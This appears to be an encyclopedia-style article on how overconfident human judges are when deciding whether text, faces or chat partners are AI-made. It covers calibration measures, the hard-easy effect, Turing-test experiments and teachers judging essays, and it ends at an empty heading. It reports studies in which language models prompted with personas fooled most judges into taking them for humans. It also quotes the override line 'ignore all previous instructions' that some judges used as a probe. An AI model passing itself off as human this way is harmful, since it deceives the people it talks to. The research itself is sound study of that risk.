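# Overconfident human judges in AI evaluation

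## How people judge AI output and how their confidence is measured

Much of what researchers and the public believe about AI systems rests on people's judgments of what those systems produce. These judges may be crowd workers, students in experiments, specialists or ordinary users. Psychologists call judges overconfident when their stated confidence is, on average, higher than their accuracy. Overconfidence is different from inaccuracy. A judge who is right 90% of the time but always claims to be certain is overconfident, while one who is right 60% of the time and claims 60% confidence is not.

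People who judge AI output do one of three tasks. One is detection, which means deciding whether a person or an AI made something. For example, someone scrolling through a feed might wonder whether a clip of a glacier breaking up was really filmed. Researchers use detection to test how lifelike AI conversation, writing and pictures have become, but developers rarely train models on these judgments.

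Verification means deciding whether an AI's answer, argument or program is correct. For example, a programmer asks a chatbot for a function that sorts invoices by date, then reads the code and decides whether to run it. Evaluators rely on people to verify answers that no program can mark. People also write and check a test's answer key, and their right-or-wrong labels can serve as training data.

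Rating means scoring the quality of an output or choosing the better of two. For example, a chatbot might show a user two drafts of a condolence letter and ask which one they prefer. Public leaderboards use choices like this to rank models, and developers use them in preference-based training. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's choices and then train the AI to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

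To measure overconfidence, researchers need to know which judgments were right, and how easy that is depends on the task. In detection experiments, they know where every item came from. In verification, they need someone who knows the answer better than the judge does. Ratings may have no right answer, since two people can reasonably prefer different outputs. Researchers then usually measure agreement with experts or with a majority instead of accuracy, and a rater who looks overconfident by that standard may only have unusual taste. Psychologists developed the study of confidence using questions with undisputed answers, so their work applies more directly to detection and verification than to rating.

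### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three errors that psychologists had long called "overconfidence". Overestimation is overrating one's own score, as when a student believes she got five of ten quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is overrating one's rank, as when a student believes her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is excessive certainty that a belief is accurate. Experimenters often test for it by asking people for a range that has a 90% chance of containing a number such as the length of the Nile. These ranges contain the true value less than half the time.

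The three kinds of overconfidence need not occur together. Overestimating one's own score and overrating oneself relative to others tend to move in opposite directions. Moore and Healy gave 82 students eighteen ten-question trivia quizzes of varying difficulty. After each quiz, the students estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. On the hard quizzes, they scored 0.71 on average and believed they had scored 1.50, yet they tended to think they had done worse than others. On the easy quizzes, they scored 8.86 on average and believed they had scored 8.64, yet they tended to think they had done better than others.

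Moore and Healy's explanation needs no vanity. Someone who has just finished a quiz has only a rough feeling for how it went, so a sensible estimate falls between that feeling and what the person expected beforehand:

estimate = w × (score expected beforehand) + (1 − w) × (score suggested by the feeling)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the feeling gets vaguer. A student who expected 5 and scored 1 will therefore tend to report something above 1. She knows even less about other people, so her estimate of their scores stays closer to 5. She overestimates her own score and still concludes that the others scored higher. Moore and Healy concede that the theory offers little basis for predicting when overprecision should appear.

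Most experiments do not separate the three kinds of overconfidence this carefully. They measure confidence after each item, and on a single item overestimation and overprecision are the same thing, because someone who is too sure of an answer also overestimates their performance on it. The usual overconfidence score, mean confidence minus accuracy, therefore combines the two.

Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, tried to measure all three forms of overconfidence in people detecting AI-generated video. They showed each of 973 US adults 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them AI-generated. Participants predicted beforehand that they would classify 61.9% of the clips correctly and got 62.5% right, so on average they did not overestimate themselves. However, they ranked themselves about 13 percentile points too high. Their certainty about individual clips averaged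 63.7%, which was not significantly different from their accuracy.

That last result is hard to interpret because the confidence scale ran from 0% to 100%. With two options, a judge who is less than 50% confident should have picked the other one, yet at least one participant averaged 1%. If some people took 0% to mean a pure guess, the figure understates how sure they were.

### Measuring confidence against accuracy

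Suppose a judge gives N verdicts. Write p for the confidence stated in a verdict, between 0 and 1, and y for the outcome, 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. The simplest measure is

overconfidence = mean of p − mean of y

If a judge checks ten chatbot answers, gets six verdicts right and states 80% confidence on average, the judge's overconfidence is 80 − 60 = 20 percentage points.

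Two judges can have the same accuracy and average confidence, yet one's confidence can be much more useful than the other's. Ana states 90% for each of her six right verdicts and 65% for each of her four wrong ones. Ben states 90% for five verdicts and 70% for the other five, and three verdicts in each group are right. Both judges are right 60% of the time and average 80% confidence, but only Ana's confidence helps identify which verdicts to trust. The degree to which confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones is called resolution, or metacognitive sensitivity in some of the literature. The example of Ana and Ben adapts one in *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014).

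Calibration is how closely people's stated confidence matches the share of their verdicts that are correct at each confidence level. People are usually overconfident. In typical results summarised by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), about 75% of the answers people gave with 90% confidence were correct. About 20% of the answers they gave with complete certainty were wrong, even though they were willing to bet money on them.

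A common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts verdicts into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps by group size:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of verdicts in group m, and acc_m and conf_m are the group's accuracy and mean confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) uses ten equal groups and an eleventh for claims of exactly 100% confidence. It reports overconfidence separately because the formula ignores whether a group's confidence is above or below its accuracy.

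The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)², so lower is better. It belongs to the proper scoring rules, under which judges do best by reporting what they really believe. It also splits into three parts, which Fleming and Lau set out as

Brier = O + C − R

The term O = a(1 − a), where a is overall accuracy, depends only on how often the judge is right. The calibration penalty is C = Σ (n_m / N)(conf_m − acc_m)². Resolution, R = Σ (n_m / N)(acc_m − a)², grows as accuracy differs more between the judge's confident and hesitant verdicts. The figures for Ana and Ben follow.

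| Measure | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Mean confidence | 80% | 80% |
| Overconfidence | 20 points | 20 points |
| Expected calibration error | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Resolution (R) | 0.24 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.175 | 0.29 |

Ben has the better calibration error, but Ana has the better Brier score. Ana's calibration is worse because she reports 65% confidence in verdicts that are all wrong. But she is the more useful judge for anyone who has time to recheck four of the ten answers, because her four least confident verdicts are exactly her errors. Rechecking Ben's five least confident verdicts would find two errors, the same number as in his other five. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes a more extreme judge, who gives wrong answers 99% confidence but whose ratings still separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

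Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor resolution. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) makes this point about AI systems. Engineers can often rescale a system's confidence scores afterward, but improving resolution typically requires changing the model or its training. The same is true of people. With enough past verdicts, an evaluator could learn to treat Ana's 65% as a warning. The best anyone can do with Ben is replace all his numbers with 60%, which would be calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide what to check.

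Low accuracy limits a judge's resolution because, as Fleming and Lau point out, a judge who is purely guessing cannot tell the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. They recommend comparing a judge's resolution with the best that the judge's accuracy would allow. Without that adjustment, a lack of evidence will look like a lack of self-knowledge in judges who score near chance on a detection task.

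Accuracy itself needs taking apart, because it mixes skill with a lean towards one answer. In verification, sensitivity (s) is the share of correct answers that a judge approves, and the false positive rate (f) is the share of wrong answers that the judge approves. Signal detection theory combines them into

d′ = z(s) − z(f)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve: z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A judge who approves right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0. A companion measure, the criterion c = −½[z(s) + z(f)], gives the lean, and a negative value marks a judge who approves readily.

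Suppose a lenient judge accepts 90% of correct answers (s = 0.9) and 40% of wrong ones (f = 0.4), while a strict judge accepts 60% of correct answers (s = 0.6) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.1). Both have a d′ of about 1.53, and both are right 75% of the time when half the answers are correct. If 90% of the answers are correct, the lenient judge is right 87% of the time and the strict judge 63%, although neither judge's skill has changed.

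For detection, researchers usually treat "made by AI" as the signal, so s is the share of AI-made items that the judge calls AI. Xue and colleagues' participants had an average d′ of 0.66. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows why the lean should be measured separately from d′. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached a d′ of 3.41, against about 2.4 for young adults, and identified every AI portrait. But it also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI, which lowered its balanced accuracy to 88.6%, about the same as the 88.5% for people in their twenties.

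### The hard-easy effect

People look much more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported in 1977 that people were overconfident on sets of general-knowledge questions where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on sets where they got more right. This pattern, called the hard-easy effect, implies that researchers can find almost any amount of overconfidence by choosing how hard the questions are. Critics have argued that part of the effect comes from how researchers choose questions and how they subtract accuracy from confidence to measure overconfidence.

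One complaint about overconfidence studies is that they use trick questions. For example, most people are surprised to learn that Rome is further north than New York. If a quiz writer picks many such facts, people whose rules of thumb work well in ordinary life will look overconfident. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, tested this by pooling studies with two-option questions. They compared 95 samples of hand-picked questions with 35 samples drawn at random from a defined domain, such as all pairs of large German cities. Mean confidence was 73% in both, but accuracy was 64% on the hand-picked questions and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence fell from 9 points to 1.

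The other complaint is about noise. A judge who is always 75% confident and has a true accuracy of 75% will look 5 points underconfident if luck raises the score on one test to 80%, and 5 points overconfident if it lowers the score on another to 70%. Low scores go with overconfidence here because overconfidence is calculated as confidence minus the score. Errors in using the confidence scale have a similar effect, since someone near 100% can err only downwards and someone near 50% only upwards. When Juslin and colleagues corrected their own data for both problems, the slope relating overconfidence to accuracy shrank from −0.63 to −0.20 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. They warn that errors in the two corrections may add up.

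Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, turned the point about noise into a short derivation. Let a be a judge's accuracy on a test, p̄ the mean confidence and OC = p̄ − a the overconfidence. Across tests,

cov(a, OC) = cov(a, p̄) − var(a) = sd(a) × [sd(p̄) × corr(a, p̄) − sd(a)]

The result is negative, which is called the hard-easy effect, whenever mean confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. Confidence nearly always varies less, because it stays between 0.5 and 1 in a two-option choice, while accuracy is an average of zeros and ones. Even a judge whose confidence matches the true chance of being right on every item will show the effect. Merkle concludes that researchers can't infer anything from its presence about how people arrive at their confidence.

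Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), who defended the older view, had already answered part of this in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*. They pointed to studies in which random sampling did not remove overconfidence on hard material. For instance, people comparing the populations of randomly chosen US states were 75% confident and 68% right. They also noted that the gap between mean confidence and accuracy stays the same whichever of the two is plotted against the other. Juslin and colleagues replied that overconfidence on hard sets is to be expected from the artefacts. They argued that overconfidence on representative questions that people mostly get right would be more telling, and they found no significant example of it.

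Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, ran three experiments designed to remove the statistical effects, and some overconfidence remained. It was slight for two-option questions and pronounced when people had to give ranges, and it varied with the subject matter but not with difficulty. The most reasonable conclusion seems to be that the slope is largely an artefact, and that the average gap between confidence and accuracy is sometimes real but depends on the format and the topic.

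What remains of the slope may also have a rational explanation. A judge who cannot tell how hard an item is has to average over the possible difficulties, as *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* shows with a mathematical model, and will then be too sure on hard items and not sure enough on easy ones. Michael and colleagues' work with eleven language models, most of them released in 2024 and 2025, fits this account. They asked each model to guess a person's age at death from sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess was right to within a given number of years. The true chance comes from official life tables, so lucky guesses cannot distort the comparison. For a one-year margin, the models' stated chance averaged 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%. The slope of overconfidence on difficulty averaged 0.73 for ordinary chat models but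 only 0.17 for reasoning models, whose confidence followed the difficulty much more closely.

Comparisons between people have the same problem. When Xue and colleagues split their participants by accuracy, the bottom quarter had predicted they would get 59% of the clips right and got 45%, while the top quarter had predicted 64% and got 82%. They considered this consistent with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least able misjudge themselves most. But with 18 clips and a typical accuracy of 62.5%, luck alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 11 points. The observed standard deviation was 14, so many people in the bottom quarter must have been unlucky rather than unskilled.

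Overconfidence in judging AI output is hard to compare with overconfidence on other tasks. Many detection tasks are hard, and a judge who is right half the time cannot appear underconfident on a scale that starts at 50%. A 20-point gap between confidence and accuracy on such a task therefore does not show that people assess their own accuracy less well when judging AI than when answering trivia. A test built from AI answers that look right but are wrong resembles a quiz full of trick questions, so confidence measured on it may not carry over to everyday use.

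People who rely on someone's stated confidence have a grievance if it is too high, whatever the statistical cause of the gap between confidence and accuracy. Brenner and colleagues give the example of a client whose lawyer is 99% sure of winning but turns out to be right only 75% of the time at that level of confidence.

### What overconfidence adds to error

Overconfidence in judges of AI can add to the harm done by inaccuracy, most obviously by affecting decisions that depend on confidence, such as whether to check a source, ask a colleague or hold back a verdict. For example, suppose Ana gives ten verdicts and rechecks every one in which she has less than 75% confidence, and that rechecking always finds the truth. She rechecks four, corrects all four and ends with ten right. If each of her confidence ratings were ten points higher, her first verdicts would be just as accurate and her resolution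 would be unchanged, but no rating would fall below 75%, so she would recheck nothing and leave all four errors in place.

When nobody acts on a rater's confidence, overconfidence does no direct harm. If a rater picks the worse of two chatbot replies, the training set is damaged equally whether the rater felt sure or torn. Overconfidence could still matter indirectly, if it leads a rater to skip a fact-check or a developer to pay for too few second opinions.

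There is little direct evidence on the added harm. When Xue and colleagues entered all three kinds of overconfidence into one statistical model, only excessive certainty was consistently associated with willingness to share a clip with family or friends. It was associated with more willingness to share clips that people judged human-made and less willingness to share those they judged AI-generated, which suggests that certainty makes people act on their judgment whether or not it is correct. But participants reported their judgment, certainty and willingness to share in the same trial, so the study cannot show that certainty caused the willingness to share.

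The literature review in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), a study of deepfake detection, also links overconfidence to less checking against outside sources. In *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, Sieck and Arkes (2005) studied people who guessed prospective jurors' views on physician-assisted suicide and could consult a statistical equation that classified 77% of the jurors correctly. They attribute people's reluctance to use such help partly to overconfidence in their own intuition.

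## Turing tests: judging who is human in conversation

The best-known detection task is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with hidden partners and decides who is human. Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think, and philosophers have argued since about what passing would prove. Turing test experiments show at least as much about the judges as about the machines, and several recent ones also recorded how sure the judges were.

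### Turing's game and the first programs

Turing started from a party game in which a man and a woman, both out of sight, answer a judge's written questions. The man pretends to be the woman, and the judge tries to tell which is which. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the judge would be wrong as often as before. He also predicted that by about the year 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Some later writers took this to mean that a machine passes if it fools 30% of judges, but, as *Who are you?* (2026) points out, the prediction was never part of the criterion. Most researchers now compare the rate at which machines fool judges with 50%, the rate expected if judges were guessing.

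Modern tests come in two versions. In the two-party version, the judge talks to one partner, or "witness", and says whether it is a person or a machine. In the three-party version, the judge talks to one of each and says which is the person. The two-party version is easier to run, but its results reflect both the judge's skill and any bias towards one answer, since a judge who suspects everybody will catch every machine and misjudge every person. In the three-party version, the judge knows that exactly one witness is human and can compare the two directly. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, expected this to make the machine's task harder. They note that judges in earlier three-party tests correctly identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

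Worries about fallible judges go back to the first chatbots. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what a user typed and answering with stock phrases. Users still credited it with human qualities, a tendency known as the ELIZA effect. PARRY, a program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, imitated a patient with paranoid schizophrenia. When Colby and colleagues asked psychiatrists in 1972 to tell its interviews from those of real patients, the psychiatrists did about as well as chance. The role probably helped, because psychiatrists would expect evasive or disconnected answers from such a patient.

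Most programs did badly in Turing tests for decades. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest with expert judges, ended in 2020 without a winner of its main award. Language models have done better. In a 2023 online game called "Human or Not", more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either another person or a language model. They correctly identified 73% of the people but only 60% of the machines.

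### Tests with one partner

Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a similar game on a public website with a five-minute limit. They tested 45 combinations of model, settings and instructions, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Judges accepted real people as human in 66% of games. GPT-4's rate ranged from 6% to 50% depending on its instructions, and the most successful instructions told it to be young and a little sassy, to type in lower case and to spell badly. ELIZA's rate was 22%, higher than every version of GPT-3.5, partly because some judges thought their partner was too bad to be a current AI.

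*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a later, controlled experiment with paid online workers, 402 of whom judged one partner each. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 played a slightly revised form of the earlier persona. Judges took it for a human in 54% of games, compared with 50% for GPT-3.5, 22% for ELIZA and 67% for real people.

The title slightly overstates what these figures show. GPT-4's 54% was statistically indistinguishable from 50%, but the judges accepted real people as human significantly more often than GPT-4, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. The rates give a d′, which measures skill separately from a judge's bias toward either answer, of about 0.3 for GPT-4 and 1.2 for ELIZA. The judges also mistook a third of the real people for machines. When Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) published the work, they added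 a replication with students in which real people no longer had an advantage. Judges accepted GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as human 77% of the time and real people 71% of the time.

### Choosing between a person and a machine

For the three-party study, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. Each took part in eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness, without feedback between rounds. The judge saw both conversations side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which witness they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The analysis covers 1,023 rounds.

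The models were GPT-4.5 (released by OpenAI in February 2025), LLaMa-3.1-405B (released by Meta in July 2024) and GPT-4o. ELIZA served as a check that judges were paying attention. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa had a persona prompt telling them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In their other games, and in all of GPT-4o's, the models had a minimal prompt that told them to convince the judge they were human and gave some background about the game. The table shows the share of games in which judges picked the machine as the human. Its last column comes from a later experiment with 15-minute games.

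| Machine | Students, 5 min | Online workers, 5 min | Online workers, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across the two groups, judges chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human in 73% of five-minute games, LLaMa with the persona in 56% and ELIZA in 23%.

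Judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human in 185 of 254 games (73%). If they had been guessing, they would have picked it in about 127, give or take 8, so they must have noticed real differences between the two witnesses and drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines talk, and a machine can match that idea better than a real person does. They suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well if told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

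An overall figure close to 50% is harder to interpret. LLaMa's 56% combines results from students who did slightly better than chance and workers who did clearly worse. Judges can also score near chance either because the witnesses are alike or because the judges miss real differences. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) separated these two possibilities using pairs of short written answers to questions about characters in a story, one from a person and the other from GPT-4 or GPT-5. A simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation identified the source 98% of the time for GPT-4 and about 93% of the time for GPT-5. When people had to pick the human answer, their d′ was 1.10 against GPT-4 and only 0.27 against GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 2.01 on the same task. So GPT-5's answers still contained plenty of evidence about their source, but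 people used little of it. However, these judges could not ask questions, and a live conversation may offer different clues.

### How confident the judges were

In the 2024 two-party study, judges who mistook GPT-4 for a human reported an average confidence of 73%, which Jones and Bergen cite as a sign that the judges were not guessing. This figure needs care as evidence of overconfidence because it covers only wrong verdicts. A fair test would also include the judges who correctly said "human". Judges said "human" for 67% of people and 54% of GPT-4 partners, so if half the partners had been people and half GPT-4, that verdict would have been right 55% of the time. Judges who were 73% confident in all those verdicts would have been overconfident by 18 points, but this assumes they were as sure about real people as about GPT-4. Jones and Bergen also print four example games, and in three of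 them the judge was wrong but 100% confident. They selected these games as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common such errors were.

The confidence scale in the three-party study ran from 0% to 100%, where 0% meant a total guess. Because judges chose between two witnesses, a total guess had a 50% chance of being right. A judge who used the scale evenly would therefore mark 80% for a verdict with a 90% chance of being right, so the ratings can't be compared directly with accuracy.

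Judges facing GPT-4.5 with the persona were right 27% of the time. Even if they had all marked "total guess", which implies a 50% chance of being right, they would have been 23 points too confident. But no judge knew which machine was in the game, and singling out the most deceptive one afterwards is like scoring a quiz only on its trick questions. Over all 1,023 games, including those against ELIZA and the models with minimal prompts, the wins and losses give an accuracy of 53%. Students were right 61% of the time and online workers 47%, so the workers as a group were overconfident unless nearly all their confidence marks were close to zero.

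Evidence is also mixed on whether confident verdicts were more often right. In the two-party study, surer judges were more often right about ELIZA, but the relationship was weaker for the GPT models and reversed for real people. This may be because people feel surer when they say "machine" than when they say "human". That alone would make confident verdicts more often right when the partner was a machine and more often wrong when it was a person.

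At the end of the three-party study, judges also estimated their overall accuracy. Students who gave higher estimates tended to be more accurate, but Jones and Bergen found no such relationship among online workers. Each person judged only about four games, so luck had a large effect on individual scores and could have hidden a real relationship among the workers. The correlation among students also doesn't show whether their estimates were too high on average.

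In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones said that people should be much less confident that a stranger online is human. This is different from advising them to answer "machine" more often, which would catch more machines but also lead judges to reject more real people. The two-party judges already rejected a third of the real people.

### Which questions worked

In 61% of the five-minute three-party games, judges made small talk about the witness's day, job or other personal details, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They asked the sort of knowledge and reasoning questions that Turing had imagined in only 12% of games. Judges were most accurate when they wrote something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried to override the machine's instructions with a line such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few tried either.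 Jones and Bergen could not tell whether these tricks improved accuracy or whether more accurate judges happened to use them.

Judges were least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Weather was also a poor topic in the 2023 study, as were daily activities and opinions. But human experiences were one of the best topics in 2023, and in the 2024 study judges who asked about them were right 75% of the time. The studies' designs differ, so the comparison is loose, but Jones and Bergen plausibly suggest that questions about human experiences would fail because training data contain a great deal of writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

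Knowledge of language models has not reliably helped judges. In the 2023 study, judges who said they knew something about the subject were more accurate than those who knew nothing, and judges also improved as they played more games. The 2024 study and the 15-minute experiment found no benefit from knowledge, and the five-minute three-party study found no consistent benefit. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were better at identifying GPT-5's answer when asked which answer was the AI's, but no better when asked which was the human's.

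A Finnish experiment suggests that outdated knowledge can mislead judges. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran 36 three-party games in Finnish in May 2026, with ChatGPT 5.2 as the machine. They expected it to struggle because Finnish text is scarce in training data and everyday spoken Finnish differs greatly from the written language. Judges shared that expectation. In 23 exchanges they cited colloquial language as a reason to think a witness was human, and they were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. In earlier games between people, language had been the best way to expose an impostor from outside a community. The judges applied the same test to a machine that could imitate colloquial Finnish.

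The same judges did better when they looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories, tastes and routines, but those who used this approach at least once were less confident in their final verdict. Confidence seems to have depended partly on the kind of cue judges looked for.

### Reading someone else's conversation

Online, people more often read conversations between strangers than question anyone themselves. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, called this a displaced Turing test. They took 500 transcripts from the 2023 website study, half with human witnesses, and asked 109 students to judge 50 each. The students were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the original interrogators. They judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human in 78% of cases and real people in 58%, but identified ELIZA as a machine 85% of the time.

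The readers were students and the original judges were volunteers from social media, so some of the gap may come from differences between the groups. Reading is still plausibly harder, because a reader cannot follow up on a suspicious answer or notice how long a reply took. Readers also did worse on longer transcripts. Rathi and colleagues think this may be because the original judges could stop early once they felt sure, so short conversations were more likely to contain something revealing.

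This study also tests self-knowledge better than the three-party games, because each reader judged 50 items. Rathi and colleagues found no significant correlation between readers' estimates of their own accuracy and their actual accuracy. However, the readers may have had little skill to detect, because scores in a group that performs close to chance differ mainly by luck. Accuracy rose slightly over the session even without feedback, and many readers said they had stopped looking for formal language and started to distrust forced slang.

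In an inverted Turing test, a machine is the judge. GPT-4 read the same transcripts and was right only 36% of the time, so in 2024 it could not replace a human reader. A statistical method that measures how predictable the wording is, compared with slight variations of it, was right 69% of the time, more often than any of the human or AI judges. Rathi and colleagues still consider its rate of false accusations too high for practical use.

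### Objections

Critics of the three-party result can object that the judges had no special training. Jones and Bergen reply that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use predicted accuracy. This only partly answers the objection, because someone who reports knowing a lot about chatbots is not necessarily good at telling them from humans. Jones and Bergen accept that a test with specialists in AI or psychology might find people who can do so reliably.

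The judges also had little reason to try hard. Students received course credit and workers received payment, and Jones and Bergen agree that rewarding accuracy might have improved their judgments. But inattention cannot be the main explanation, because the same people picked the human over ELIZA 77% of the time, and inattentive judging would push results towards 50%, not to 73% in the machine's favour.

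Jones and Bergen ran 396 further games with 205 online workers to test whether five minutes is too short to expose a good imitation. These games lasted 15 minutes, and the judges exchanged nearly three times as many messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5, a model from August 2025. Judges chose it over the real person 59% of the time, a result at the edge of statistical significance. LLaMa allows a more direct comparison because it played with the same persona prompt in both experiments. It won 65% of five-minute games with online workers and 56% of 15-minute ones, a drop that could be due to chance. Extra time may help a little, but it did not bring these judges above chance. Jones and Bergen leave open what would happen over several hours.

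The most serious objection is that the result depends on the persona prompt. Without it, student judges did better than chance against GPT-4.5, and the model did not significantly outperform ELIZA. Jones and Bergen answer that every program needs instructions of some kind and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model, but they concede that the models could not work out for themselves how to seem human. This concession substantially weakens a claim about machine intelligence, but it matters less for a claim about human judges, since anyone who wants to deceive people can write a prompt. The result still applies only to machines that someone has set up to deceive, and Jones and Bergen chose this prompt because it had done best among five in a pilot study.

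Segersven and Henttonen asked the model to write its own role prompt, which reduced their own influence on the test. They also told the model how long the human's answer was, which removed one possible clue. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. With so few games, the true accuracy of decided verdicts could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds, so the experiment cannot rule out moderate skill.

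ChatGPT 5.2, released in December 2025, is the newest model in any of these conversation tests, and developers have released stronger ones since. The results for typed chat also don't carry over directly to speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken dialogue, human judges classified 73% of the conversations correctly, while nine AI models averaged 45%.

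## Judging whether a text or face was made by AI

Someone judging an essay or a portrait sees only the finished item, whereas a judge in a Turing test can ask questions. Overconfidence can also do more harm here, because a teacher who feels sure that a chatbot wrote an essay may accuse an honest student of cheating. Most of the experiments used AI models that developers have since replaced, so their accuracy figures may not apply to current models. Their findings about confidence may still apply, since those depend more on the judges.

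### Teachers reading student essays

In *Do teachers spot AI?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2024) tested teachers on short argumentative essays. German and Swiss 11th graders wrote the human essays in English. For the AI essays, the researchers gave an early version of ChatGPT the marking criteria of a standard English test and had it write one poor essay and one good one. Each participant read two essays of each kind, judged whether AI had written each one, and rated their confidence from 50% ("I guessed") to 100% ("very sure"). Because guessing between two answers is right about half the time, confidence on this scale can be compared directly with accuracy.

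In the first experiment, 89 trainee teachers correctly identified 45.1% of the AI essays and 53.7% of the student essays. In the second, 200 experienced teachers correctly identified 37.8% of the AI essays and 73.0% of the student essays. Half the essays were AI-written, so overall accuracy was 49.4% for the trainees and 55.4% for the experienced teachers.

| | Trainee teachers | Experienced teachers |
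|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.4% | 55.4% |
| Mean confidence | 77.1% | 80.1% |
| Overconfidence | 28 points | 25 points |

Neither the trainees nor the experienced teachers were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Both groups were less confident when they answered "AI" than when they answered "student", by about eight points for the trainees and about six for the experienced teachers. Fleckenstein and colleagues also describe an earlier study with GPT-2, a much weaker model, in which readers of literary texts were overconfident and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

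The experienced teachers showed some skill in judging good essays (64% correct) but none in judging poor ones (47% correct). They seem not to have expected a chatbot to write badly. Readers can calculate from the published results how sure the teachers were of each kind of verdict and how often it was right.

| Essay | Verdict | Mean confidence | Share of verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
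| Poor | Student | 83% | 48% |
| Poor | AI | 74% | 39% |
| Good | Student | 80% | 64% |
| Good | AI | 77% | 64% |

The teachers were surest when they attributed a poor essay to a student, and those verdicts were wrong slightly more often than right.

The mix of essays explains some of this overconfidence. ChatGPT wrote half the poor essays in the experiment, and few teachers would see that mix in class. If it had written only one in twenty, the same teachers would have been right about 95% of the time when they judged a poor essay to be a student's, and 83% confidence would have been too low.

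With a more ordinary mix of essays, however, the teachers' accusations would be wrong more often. Suppose ChatGPT wrote 100 of 1,000 essays and teachers answered as they did in the experiment. They would catch 38 of the 100 and accuse 243 of the 900 honest students, so about 14% of their accusations would be right. In the experiment, their confidence when they said "AI" averaged 76%. Teachers who expected less cheating would presumably accuse fewer students. The results also rest on only two ChatGPT essays, and another pair might have been easier or harder to spot.

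In *Testing the Ability of Teachers and Students to Differentiate between Essays*, Waltzer, Cox and Heyman (2023) showed 69 high school teachers and 140 students six pairs of very short essays. Each pair had one essay by ChatGPT and one by a high school student, and participants were asked which was ChatGPT's. Teachers were right 70% of the time and students 62%. English teachers did no better than teachers of other subjects, and experience with ChatGPT made no significant difference. Wrong answers tended to involve better student essays, though the difference in grades was small. If that pattern holds in classrooms, good writers are more likely to be falsely accused of using AI.

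Waltzer and colleagues measured participants' confidence before the test, after each answer and at the end, when participants estimated how many pairs they had got right. None of the three measures predicted accuracy. The comparisons between people are weak evidence because each person judged only six pairs, so luck alone would make individual scores vary by about 20 percentage points. The comparison between individual answers is stronger because it includes more than 1,200 answers, and it also showed no significant relationship between confidence and accuracy. These results show a failure of resolution, but they do not show that participants were overconfident on average.

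### Shared cues and agreement between judges

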